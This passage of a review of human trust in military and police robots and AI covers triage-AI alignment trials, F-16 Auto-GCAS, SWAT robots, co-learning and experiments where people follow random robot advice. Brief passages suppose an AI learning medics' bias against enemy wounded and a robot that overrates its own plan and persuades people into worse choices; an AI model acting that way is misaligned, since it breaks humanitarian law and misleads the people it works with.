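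McVay and colleagues tested whether such matching affects trust among 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant answered triage questions, then looked at decisions by several AI decision-makers and rated their trust in each. Trust was higher when an AI's decisions were closer to the participant's own, but the correlation was modest, at about 0.23, so differences in alignment explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The scores also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality triage exercise, so they do seem to measure something real about the medics.

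The delegation result looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between an aligned AI and an unadjusted one, they picked the aligned AI 85 per cent of the time. But this was a forced choice, and a medic can prefer one AI to another without wanting to hand a patient to either. Kitware's own accounts blur this difference. Its first account says the goal of the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, was to raise the preference for aligned over unadjusted AI from 60 to 85 per cent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 per cent, which is far more ambitious. McVay and colleagues' result meets the first goal but provides little evidence about the second.

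Supporters of the programme can fairly argue that when there is no right answer, as with two equally injured patients, the AI's job is to match the medic's priorities and there is no other outcome to measure. Many triage decisions also depend on facts, such as how long a patient can survive without treatment, and an AI can get those wrong even if it shares all the medic's values. The obvious next experiment is to have an aligned AI make some medical errors and see whether medics still catch them.

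An army also shouldn't copy some of its medics' priorities into an AI. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. An AI that learned to put a comrade ahead of a more seriously wounded enemy might win a medic's trust by helping to break that rule. Medics' preferences can matter when injuries are comparable, but a system that learns them needs a fixed limit on when it applies them.

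Britain has run trials with the programme's methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes sessions with medics in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The researchers first measured the medics' priorities using scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality. Besides merit and affiliation, they looked at how medics weighed how long and how well a patient might live after treatment. The medics then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic.

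The lead medic was an AI, but the participants learned this only after the exercise. Hiding it separated the effect of shared priorities from people's general feelings about machines, but it also meant the trial measured willingness to delegate to a like-minded colleague. A medic might accept a colleague's judgement about who deserves treatment first and still refuse to let a machine make the same decision. Dstl gave no results in its account, but said it would use the findings in its research on teams of people and AI.

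## How people adapt to robots over weeks and months

People also adapt to robots, usually without anyone planning it. Over a few months with the same robot, an operator changes which tasks they give it and what they check, and gets used to its faults. Most experiments on trust end within a day, so they capture little of this.

### What people change

The most visible change is in the tasks people give the robot. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) describes a trial in which a drone called Rogue 1 could clear the ground ahead, after which "we can send the vehicles up". Once a unit works in that order, everyone in the vehicles, including people who have never seen the drone's pictures, relies on its all-clear.

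Units also reorganise around their machines. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes an experimental platoon of 18 infantry soldiers whose two squads each had both drones and ground robots. During live experiments, the platoon regrouped into an air section and a ground section with separate leaders. Soldiers who work with only one kind of robot probably get to know it better, but fewer soldiers can then judge both kinds.

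People can also change how often they check a robot, though experience alone may not teach them which robots to check. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an experiment in which about 160 people supervised four simulated drones that identified targets automatically. Participants could open each image before judging whether the drone was right. For some of them, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time and the other three were always right. Those who didn't know this checked and trusted all four drones about equally. Those who did know checked the faulty drone more, but they also checked the three perfect drones more than participants whose four drones were all perfect did.

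There is little evidence on how people change their phrasing and pace over months. In Heron and Lau's study, five sessions failed because the robot couldn't understand what people said. Someone who used that robot for a month would probably learn to speak in short sentences and pause between them. Their sessions would then stop failing, but a new user would still have trouble because the speech recognition would not have improved.

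A workaround can improve one operator's calibration while hiding the fault from everyone else. Suppose a police drone's detector finds 95 per cent of people when it flies low and 60 per cent when it flies high. Its operator notices and flies low on every search. The operator's trust now about matches the detector's accuracy at each height. But the department's records show a 95 per cent detection rate, so the manufacturer has no reason to fix the fault. The detector will still find only 60 per cent of people when the next operator flies high, or when power lines force the same operator to do so.

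If the drone learns from its own missions, flying low to work around the detector's fault also means it collects almost none of the high-altitude pictures it needs, so retraining does little to fix the fault. If a later update does fix the detector, the operator may keep flying low for months, covering less ground for no benefit.

Operators can avoid most of the problems a workaround causes by reporting it. A note such as "misses people from above 60 metres" helps the next operator and shows the manufacturer what to repair. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) recommends that the US military learn from how private companies feed users' reports into later updates. Switching a function off without recording the reason is worse than working around it, because a function that is off produces no errors to learn from.

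### Three years with a system that takes the controls

Some American fighter pilots switched off their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), and researchers asked them why. The system takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands it back to the pilot. It follows fixed rules, but engineers kept improving it while pilots used it. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) traces its development back to 1983 or earlier and describes fierce resistance from pilots.

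The Air Force Research Laboratory studied pilots' trust in the system from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021) gives a total of roughly 500 F-16 pilots and summarises each year's results in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
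| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. If so, about two thirds had never experienced one even in the third year, when all the pilots trusted the system. Much of their trust must have come from something other than experiencing an activation.

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it off or disabled it for formation flying. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions that the system had already saved an F-16 over Syria. Lyons calls a later rescue the tipping point, when the system saved a student pilot and a video of it circulated among pilots. Pilots also practised with a related function that lets them trigger a recovery themselves, so the manoeuvre became familiar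 before they needed it.

A video of a rescue is evidence that the system can work, but it gives little indication of how often the system works. Accounts of rescues also spread more easily than accounts of failures, because a pilot whom the system doesn't save may not survive to describe what happened.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, analysed interviews from the first year and found that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately, with a healthy scepticism. Pilots tended to blame its faults on hardware, which helped preserve their trust in the system as a whole. Their trust is well calibrated if the hardware is at fault, but if the software is at fault, blaming the hardware lets the problem persist.

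Ho and colleagues also found that a display cue, a pair of chevrons that warn of an approaching recovery, could change how pilots fly. By the third year, according to Lyons, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, which means diving to fire at a target on the ground. The chevrons made the system predictable, which is a good reason to trust it more. But a pilot who times a dive by them is using a last defence as an ordinary instrument, and so has less margin if it fails.

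One fault did reach the system's engineers. In the second year, pilots grew concerned about a new kind of nuisance. The researchers were passing their results to the engineers, and by the third year a fix was on its way. Meanwhile, pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over it. A good workaround, like this one, lets pilots cope with a fault without keeping it from the engineers.

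The study has several weaknesses as evidence about trust. The number of survey responses fell by nearly half, and the pilots who kept answering may have been the keenest. Lyons describes trust in words and reports group results for each year, which can't show how any one pilot changed. The system, the training and the stories all changed at once, so their effects can't be separated. Trust that is "very high and universal" is not necessarily well calibrated. ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared in 2017, list four confirmed saves, but judging calibration would also require the numbers of missed and needless recoveries.

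Some civilian driving studies are better designed to show how people adapt over time. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, each drove a test car ten times. Following the same people lets researchers see when trust settles. Time alone doesn't seem to give drivers a good mental model, though. The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology* tested drivers after six months with driver-assistance systems. Their understanding and driving both fell between the benchmarks that an earlier study had set for people with strong and weak mental models.

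### Soldiers and police officers with ground robots

Pilots had years to get used to Auto-GCAS, but soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, had much less time with robotic combat vehicles in 2020. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) studied these soldiers during live-fire gunnery and tactical exercises, in which each team combined a crewed vehicle with armed uncrewed ones. The crews often achieved qualifying scores, but *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports only low to moderate trust. Even after substantial training, soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology.

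Steering manually could be a sign of under-trust, or it could be sensible with live ammunition and an early prototype. It also limits what a gunnery test can measure, because if a crew steers manually and shoots well, its good score reflects the crew's skill more than the autonomy's performance.

In a two-week Army Research Laboratory simulation, 13 soldiers fought a human-controlled opposing force. They had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a future aircraft and drones that the formation shared. Military Times reports that the formation adapted rapidly and developed effective ways to coordinate. The soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

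Stable workload is encouraging, but it has at least two possible explanations. The soldiers may have become better at supervising the machines, or they may have stopped checking some of what the machines did. Either would make the work feel easier. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to plant errors late in the second week and count how many the soldiers caught.

The soldiers also knew that nothing in a simulation could hurt them. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reports that earlier studies of one person with one robot often found differences between how people perceive virtual and real robots. Its own experiment compared trust, workload and strategy in teams by giving people the same security task in either a virtual or a real setting. Such differences in perception could partly explain the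 contrast between Fort Carson and the simulation, although the equipment had also had six years to improve.

Lundberg and Christensen (2007), in *Assessment of Man-portable Robots for Law Enforcement Agencies*, lent a PackBot Scout to a SWAT unit (a police team for armed and high-risk incidents) for five months. They wanted to compare its use under real risk with what they had seen in military training. The team made it standard practice to bring the robot on regular missions and used it during negotiations. Bringing a robot along takes little effort, so the officers' choice to do so shows that they found it worth having, but not how much they relied on it.

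*Using Ground Robots for a Tactical Advantage* (2015), from Mississippi State University, describes a longer collaboration with the police department in Starkville, Mississippi. The university's Cindy Bethel spent a year observing the department, which then spent three years integrating robots into its training. The aim was to fit the robot to the team more than the reverse. In the university's *SWAT Robotics*, her colleague Daniel Carruth describes adding a robot "in a way that doesn't negatively impact their ability to do their jobs".

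Bethel, Carruth and Garrison (2012), in *Discoveries from integrating robots into SWAT team training exercises*, report two field evaluations of where the robot should go, in which officers preferred it to enter first rather than last. Officers could prefer this however much they trusted the robot. A robot at the front can draw fire or spot a gunman, and if it does neither, the officers are no worse off. Officers need to trust it more if it is at the back, because it has to guard them while they face away from it. The preference may therefore show only that officers will give a robot the job in which its failure would harm them least.

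The Starkville work lasted years, but it took place in training and mostly with one department. In *Challenges with the Integration of Robotics into Tactical Team Operations*, Carruth and Bethel (2017) write that robots can sense and act at a safe distance, but that significant research challenges remain in getting their full benefit. None of these police projects tracked trust and checking in the same officers for long enough to show whether one followed the other.

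### Relationship equity

People who have worked together for years often forgive each other's mistakes. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, propose that something similar happens with robots. They define relationship equity as an emotional resource that predicts goodwill between two partners. Helpful acts increase it, and harmful ones reduce it.

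The partners prefer informal, unspoken arrangements when the balance is high and explicit agreements about who does what when it is low. Each partner also predicts how trustworthy the other is, weighs the risk of the current arrangement and decides how far to trust. Their next joint task shows whether the prediction was right. In the model, this process is called passive calibration. In active calibration, a partner deliberately tries to repair the other's trust after a failure or reduce it when it has grown too high.

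The Beta model of trust also uses a running tally, but only of successes and failures. Relationship equity includes everything else that happened between the partners as well. Researchers could test the resulting prediction that two operators who have seen the same successes and failures will react differently to the next failure if only one of their robots has been considerate.

In a single session, Manor and colleagues found that students followed an incompetent robot dog about as often as a competent one if it had paid attention to them. This offers some support for the idea that goodwill can sustain trust in a robot that performs poorly. De Visser and colleagues mention an early study in which people's trust in uncrewed vehicles grew with experience even though the vehicles made many mistakes. Either goodwill or familiarity could explain that result. De Visser and colleagues' own experiment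 with four drones doesn't test the idea, because it examined how people's distrust spreads from one machine to others.

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a Delft master's thesis by Guo (2026; not the Guo behind the Beta model), provides a more direct test. Participants built block structures with guidance from either a person or a human-like robot. The partner gave good guidance at first, then made a mistake, then apologised, explained and promised to do better. Participants rated their trust after each stage.

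Participants trusted the robot less than the human at the start, but lost less trust in it after a mistake. Their trust then recovered fully in the robot and almost fully in the human. Over the experiment, they came to rate the robot as more benevolent, meaning that it seemed to care more about them. Their willingness to rely on it did not increase as much, and the gap in willingness to rely on the robot and the human widened again at the end.

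Goodwill towards a robot can therefore grow even when the robot makes a mistake, but people may not act on it. That is reassuring for anyone worried about over-trust, but if goodwill doesn't predict reliance, the theory of relationship equity is of little use to a commander. The experiment also covered only three rounds of building with blocks, while the theory is about long relationships. The theory is plausible, but it will have only a little short-term evidence until someone follows the same operators and robots for months.

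The idea also has a risk. Suppose a squad has a high balance of goodwill with its robot and has dropped its formal checks. If an update then makes the robot worse, the squad will notice late and forgive the first few errors because of goodwill built up with the old version.

### The robots that soldiers mourned and destroyed

Soldiers have become strongly attached to bomb-disposal robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Will Human Soldiers Ever Trust Their Robot Comrades?* describes a funeral at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, for Boomer, a robot that a roadside bomb had blown apart. Boomer was a MARCbot, which weighs a little over 30 pounds and looks a bit like a toy truck. Soldiers played "Taps", fired a salute and gave the robot a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart.

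The same article quotes a Marine whose team hated its robot. It accelerated for no reason and steered erratically. Two or three times a week it drove into a ditch beside a suspected bomb, and each time the team had to call out bomb-disposal specialists. One day the Marines drove it over a pressure plate and blew it up.

One article argues that the Pentagon's researchers on trust want more soldiers to play "Taps" for their robots and fewer to enjoy destroying them. But the Marines had judged their robot accurately, so persuading them to trust it more would have made them less safe. They needed the robot repaired, and blowing it up destroyed the best evidence of what was wrong with it.

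Attachment could make soldiers take more risks, either by exposing themselves to save a robot or by hesitating to send it forward. Ososky and colleagues repeat a story of a soldier who ran under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, which suggests that the first can happen. Boomer's funeral is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team evidently kept sending Boomer to bombs, despite their affection, until one destroyed it.

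These are anecdotes, repeated because they are unusual, and they can't show how common attachment is or whether attached soldiers behave differently from others. The rescuer may have saved the robot so that nobody would have to approach the next bomb on foot. A study could answer some of these questions by giving teams a robot for several months, measuring their attachment, and then comparing how quickly they send it into danger in an exercise. It would have to include teams with unreliable robots, because they might take fewer risks to protect the robot but be in more danger when it fails.

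### Co-learning

All these people adapted to machines that stayed much the same from day to day. When the robot is learning too, each partner has to learn about a partner that keeps changing. In *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, a 2025 dissertation at Delft, Van Zoelen studied this with three kinds of machine partner: a physical robot controlled by a hidden person, a virtual agent that used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and a physical robot that learned in the same way.

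Van Zoelen found that the partners usually changed how they worked together suddenly rather than gradually. They settled into a way of working, which she calls a collaboration pattern, and kept to it until something happened in the task that led them to switch. With the learning machines, people started actions that fitted the pattern, and the machine's learned behaviour also reflected it. But teams often failed to keep to a pattern that worked, and some never performed well.

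Sudden changes in how a crew and its robot work together make them harder to supervise. An officer who watches them work smoothly for a week has seen one pattern under one set of conditions. A new kind of building or a lost radio link may push them into a pattern that neither has practised.

Van Zoelen thought the teams might lose good patterns because they never talked about them. For the dissertation's final experiment, she therefore gave people a "Collaboration Book", an interface in which they could describe a pattern they had noticed. The machine could then carry out its part whenever the pattern applied. In a civilian example, a person working in a flooded street might write, "when I clear the left side, you hold the door." The interface relied on a formal vocabulary that person and machine shared. Van Zoelen compared these teams with others that did the same work without the book,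 looking at how well they performed, whether people were aware of their patterns and reused them, and how much control people felt they had.

Teams with the book improved more than teams without it, and people rated the collaboration much more highly. But the performance advantage disappeared when the task became more complex. People also began to use the book to give the machine orders, which ended the mutual adjustment that had developed in the other teams.

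Whether that counts as a failure depends on the team's purpose. Van Zoelen wanted co-learning, and the book partly replaced it with command. A soldier might well prefer command, because written patterns are easier to inspect than habits, and a commander can correct them and give them to the next crew. The drawback is that the robot contributes less of what it has learned. This may be why the book stopped helping in harder situations, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

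High ratings again did not reliably predict results. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured co-learning helped people understand their robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

Maathuis and Cools propose a military model of co-learning themselves, with equations for trust, workload and the authority a person delegates to an AI. They ran it on an imaginary cyberattack against air defences in a coastal city. Trust and delegated authority rose for about half an hour, then collapsed, and the attack met the model's test of proportionality for only 44 per cent of the planning time. No people took part. One equation also seems to run backwards:

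change in workload = *θ*₁ × task rate − *θ*₂ × (1 − *U*)

*U* is the AI's authority, so 1 − *U* is the share of work the person still does by hand. As printed, the equation makes workload fall fastest when the person does everything. The model may help in deciding what to measure, but it isn't evidence about how soldiers and machines learn together.

### A robot that estimates how stubborn its partner is

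In Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues' approach to mutual adaptation, the robot estimates how willing a person is to change strategy. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains this with a person and a robot carrying a table, who must agree whether to turn it clockwise or counter-clockwise. If they try to turn it in different directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. The probability of switching is the person's adaptability, *α* (unrelated to the *α* in the delta rule). It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches at once.

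The model also assumes that people judge what the robot is trying to do from its last few actions, because nobody remembers and analyses everything. Assuming a short memory also keeps the mathematics manageable. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies this assumption to cases where a person and a robot share control of the robot's movements.

The robot can't see *α*, so it holds out for its own strategy and watches what happens. If the robot insists *n* times in a row, the chance that the person has switched is

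1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its partner being flexible, with an *α* of 0.6, or stubborn, with an *α* of 0.1. Turning the table clockwise earns 5 points more than turning it counter-clockwise, and each step the two spend pulling against each other loses 1 point. The partner has a 0.35 chance of switching at the first step, so insisting gains 1.75 points on average, more than the 1 point lost. If the partner refuses, the probability that they are flexible falls from 50 to 31 per cent. Insisting again gains an average of 1.27 points, which still exceeds the penalty. After a second refusal, the probability falls to 16 per cent and the average gain to 0.91 points, less than the penalty, so the robot gives in and turns the table counter-clockwise.

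A robot that only adapts to its partner would follow the person's strategy from the start. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compares this approach with mutual adaptation, in which the person may also adopt the robot's strategy, in experiments on handling objects together, moving around people and sharing control. Mutual adaptation significantly improved team performance because many people adopted the robot's strategy. Trust ratings were about the same for both approaches. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of such work, lists 69 participants for the original table-carrying study, which is large for this field. Two other studies of mutual adaptation in the review had 36 and 7.

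The benefit depends on the robot correctly estimating which strategy is better. In the example, if the robot estimated that clockwise was worth 15 points more, its expected gain from every further step of insisting would be at least 1.5 points, even with a stubborn partner, so it would never give in. A robot that badly overestimated its own plan would behave the same way, and flexible people would be the first to adopt that plan. Comparable trust ratings don't rule this out, since people might rate the robot just as highly while it persuades them to do something worse.

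A high *α* isn't the same as trust, either. People may give way to end an argument over a table while still thinking they were right. On a mission, a soldier might yield to a robot at a doorway because standing there is dangerous, and the robot would record the soldier as a flexible partner.

Van Zoelen argues that a robot can adapt properly to its partner without a formal model of the person. Her learning agents did pick up shared patterns without one, but her teams often failed to keep to them. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot can explain its behaviour in terms of one number, which makes its errors easier to find, but that number leaves out why a person refused. A soldier might refuse to turn the table, for example, after seeing something behind the robot.

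### Skills that fade

A person who adapts well to a robot may become worse at working without it. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* gives the example of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots were poorly prepared to fly by hand when the aircraft suddenly lost its airspeed data and the autopilot disconnected. One crash can't show how fast skills decline, and the pilots may never have practised that situation enough to have a skill to lose. There is even less evidence about operators of police and military robots.

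Well-calibrated trust doesn't prevent operators from losing skill. Suppose a drone operator finds 85 per cent of hidden people by eye, while the detector finds 80 per cent. The operator sensibly checks every image. Under time pressure, the operator begins to leave easy images to the detector, and after a year with little practice finds only 70 per cent unaided. It is now better to let the detector decide, and the operator's trust in it may be exactly right. But if an enemy jams the detector, the unit has an operator who misses 30 per cent of people instead of 15.

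Measures of trust and reliance would not show whether an operator is losing the skill to work without the detector. Someone would have to test the operator with the detector switched off, ideally before the first mission and every few months after. Crews who do much of the work by hand, as the soldiers at Fort Carson did, lose some of the robot's benefit but keep more of this skill.

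## Experiments on following a robot that is wrong

Operators who can no longer find people by eye have little choice but to follow the detector, even when it is wrong. Operators who can still judge for themselves sometimes follow it when it is wrong too. Researchers measure how often this happens by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Drone strikes on random advice

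Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone that flew itself to 12 places. At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to remember which mark it had carried and say how sure they were, from 0 to 100. A robot gave its own view, and participants answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

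The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials regardless of who was right. It introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs, but it also agreed with them in the one practice trial. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid causing harm by never firing. Participants never learned whether any of their answers were right.

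The researchers ran the experiment first in a laboratory and then online.

| | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 adults) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
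| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Over a whole mission, accuracy would have fallen about half as much as these drops suggest, because people kept their answers when the robot agreed. Across all 12 places, it would have fallen from 72 to about 63 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to about 53 per cent online, which is still a large loss from advice that contained no information.

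Participants resisted the robot to some extent. They were less likely to change a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change "allies" to "enemies" than the reverse, so the robot could persuade them not to kill more easily than to kill. In the laboratory, people who kept their answer against the robot's advice had started out 66 per cent sure on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. Those who changed their answer were no surer afterwards, so many people followed the robot while still doubting it.

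The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, students deferred to a life-size humanoid robot about as often as to a projection of it. Online, people reversed 67.9 per cent of identifications when the robot looked and talked like a person, 68.9 per cent when it was a talking box with cameras, and 65.1 per cent when the same box only displayed text. The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more, and in both experiments people who rated it more intelligent deferred to it more often.

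Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. An especially important difference is that once the photographs had gone, participants could check the robot's assessment only against their memory. A drone operator with a live picture can look again, and people who can do so might defer to the robot less.

### When deferring is right

Changing one's mind when somebody disagrees is often sensible. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and a robot with probability *r*, their errors are independent, and only two answers are possible. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The person alone is right with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and the robot alone with probability (1 − *p*)*r*. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is therefore

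*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*)

For someone who is right 72 per cent of the time, as the students were before they heard the robot, the formula gives these results:

| Robot's accuracy, *r* | Chance that the person is right when they disagree |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 |

When the person and the robot disagree, the person should keep their own answer if they are more accurate than the robot and accept the robot's if they are less accurate. This rule holds even if their errors aren't independent. If fog sometimes misleads both of them, they disagree less often, but when they disagree, the more accurate of the two is still more likely to be right.

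Holbrook and colleagues' robot was right half the time (*r* = 0.5), so the students should have ignored it. But a person's own chance of being right, *p*, varies from one image to the next. Someone with a 55 per cent chance of being right about a particular photograph should give way to a robot that is right 65 per cent of the time, because when the two disagree, the person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right. Participants who gave way mainly when they were unsure were following a reasonable procedure.

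The participants misjudged *r*, but understandably. On a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believes the robot is better at the task should usually defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, but this would have been very difficult. A robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a typical student at about four of the 12 places, and a random one at about six. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely with the random robot as with the accurate one. For participants who think they are guessing, the number of disagreements is no evidence, because any robot disagrees with a guesser half the time.

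This is a serious objection to calling the participants careless, but they still over-trusted the robot, because over-trust doesn't depend on whether a person could have known better. They also had no evidence that the robot was better than they were. The researchers asked for ratings only at the end, so some participants may have rated the robot highly because they had just spent 12 trials following it.

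A soldier usually has better grounds for assuming that a robot is accurate, because an army normally tests equipment before issuing it. Deferring to the robot is therefore more reasonable, but it could also be more dangerous. If the army tested the robot in open country and the soldier is in a town, the soldier may be using the wrong value of *r*, even if the rule for when to defer is right.

A robot's agreement can also mislead people. When the random robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although random agreement is no evidence that they were right. An operator who planned to double-check a target might skip the check because the robot agreed.

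### Following a robot that has already failed

The drone-strike participants never saw the robot fail. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot that they had just watched perform badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, a hidden researcher first steered it into the wrong room and made it travel in a circle twice. While the volunteer was reading in the conference room, artificial smoke filled the corridor outside and set off an alarm. The robot, now brightly lit, pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit that the volunteer had come in through.

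All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly. The researchers then tested other robot failures with more volunteers, bringing the total to 42. Some followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. People began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

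The experiment was small and is now ten years old, and its result has several possible explanations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some that the researchers offered. Participants may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

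Participants also had some reason to follow the robot. The smoke was in the corridor that led to the familiar exit, so another way out might well have been safer, and a robot built for emergencies might lead them to one. The robot had made its earlier mistakes on a different task, finding a meeting room.

The evidence on whether the result replicates is mixed. In the team's simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that smoke and time pressure led people to see the real robot as an authority figure. That may be right, but the studies also differed in other ways, including whether a physical robot was present. The drone-strike experiments support the broader point that people defer to unreliable robots, but they are not entirely independent evidence because Alan Wagner worked on both projects.

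### Complacency in the laboratory

In these experiments, people paid attention to the robot's advice and then accepted it. Over a long shift, an operator may stop checking the advice altogether, which is called automation complacency.

The classic study is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In its two experiments, a total of 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability was constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching its failures. When monitoring for faults was the only task,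 people caught them efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

Later work supports the finding about steady reliability. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people consistently made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Orlando's drone operators, or a crew whose vehicle has driven well for months, work in the conditions that produce the most complacency.

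Someone who misses a failure isn't necessarily complacent. People with three tasks have to limit how often they check each one. Suppose a detector makes one error in 100 images and a check takes three seconds. An operator who checks every image spends five minutes for each error caught. This is clearly worthwhile if the error is a missed gunman, but it may not be if the operator has to steer the drone at the same time. People did well when they had only one task, which suggests that workload is a large part of the problem.

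Complacency can also cancel out an improvement in a robot that learns. Suppose a detector is wrong on 10 per cent of images and its operator catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of images end in a mistake. Retraining cuts the detector's error rate to 4 per cent. If the operator relaxes and catches only 30 per cent of the errors, 2.8 per cent of images end in a mistake, which is more than before the retraining. These numbers are invented, and a real operator might stay alert, but they show why an army should test a retrained robot together with the people who use it.

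### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than those who know nothing or a lot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this idea on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail, with either 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most trials, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

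Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

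However, the curve measures reliance by counting every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it can't show that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much. The curve is also uncertain for people who knew the most about AI, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Participants were also bad at the task, getting an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. By the deferral rule, someone with a *p* of about 0.53 should give way to almost any tested system. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of trials with advice, whether it came from people or AI. Since random advice contradicts a person in half of trials, they gave way in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements, fewer than in the drone-strike experiments. They behaved sensibly in other respects,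 changing their answers more often when the aircraft was hard to see and less often when they had done well in practice.

Liking AI may be a greater risk than knowing little about it. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with a positive view of AI seemed to be more easily misled by AI guidance. Holbrook and colleagues' finding about perceived intelligence is consistent with this. A unit may first consider an enthusiastic volunteer to operate a new robot, but that person could need the closest supervision.

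### Cadets and pilots

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, and soldiers might do better. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The researchers focused on the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

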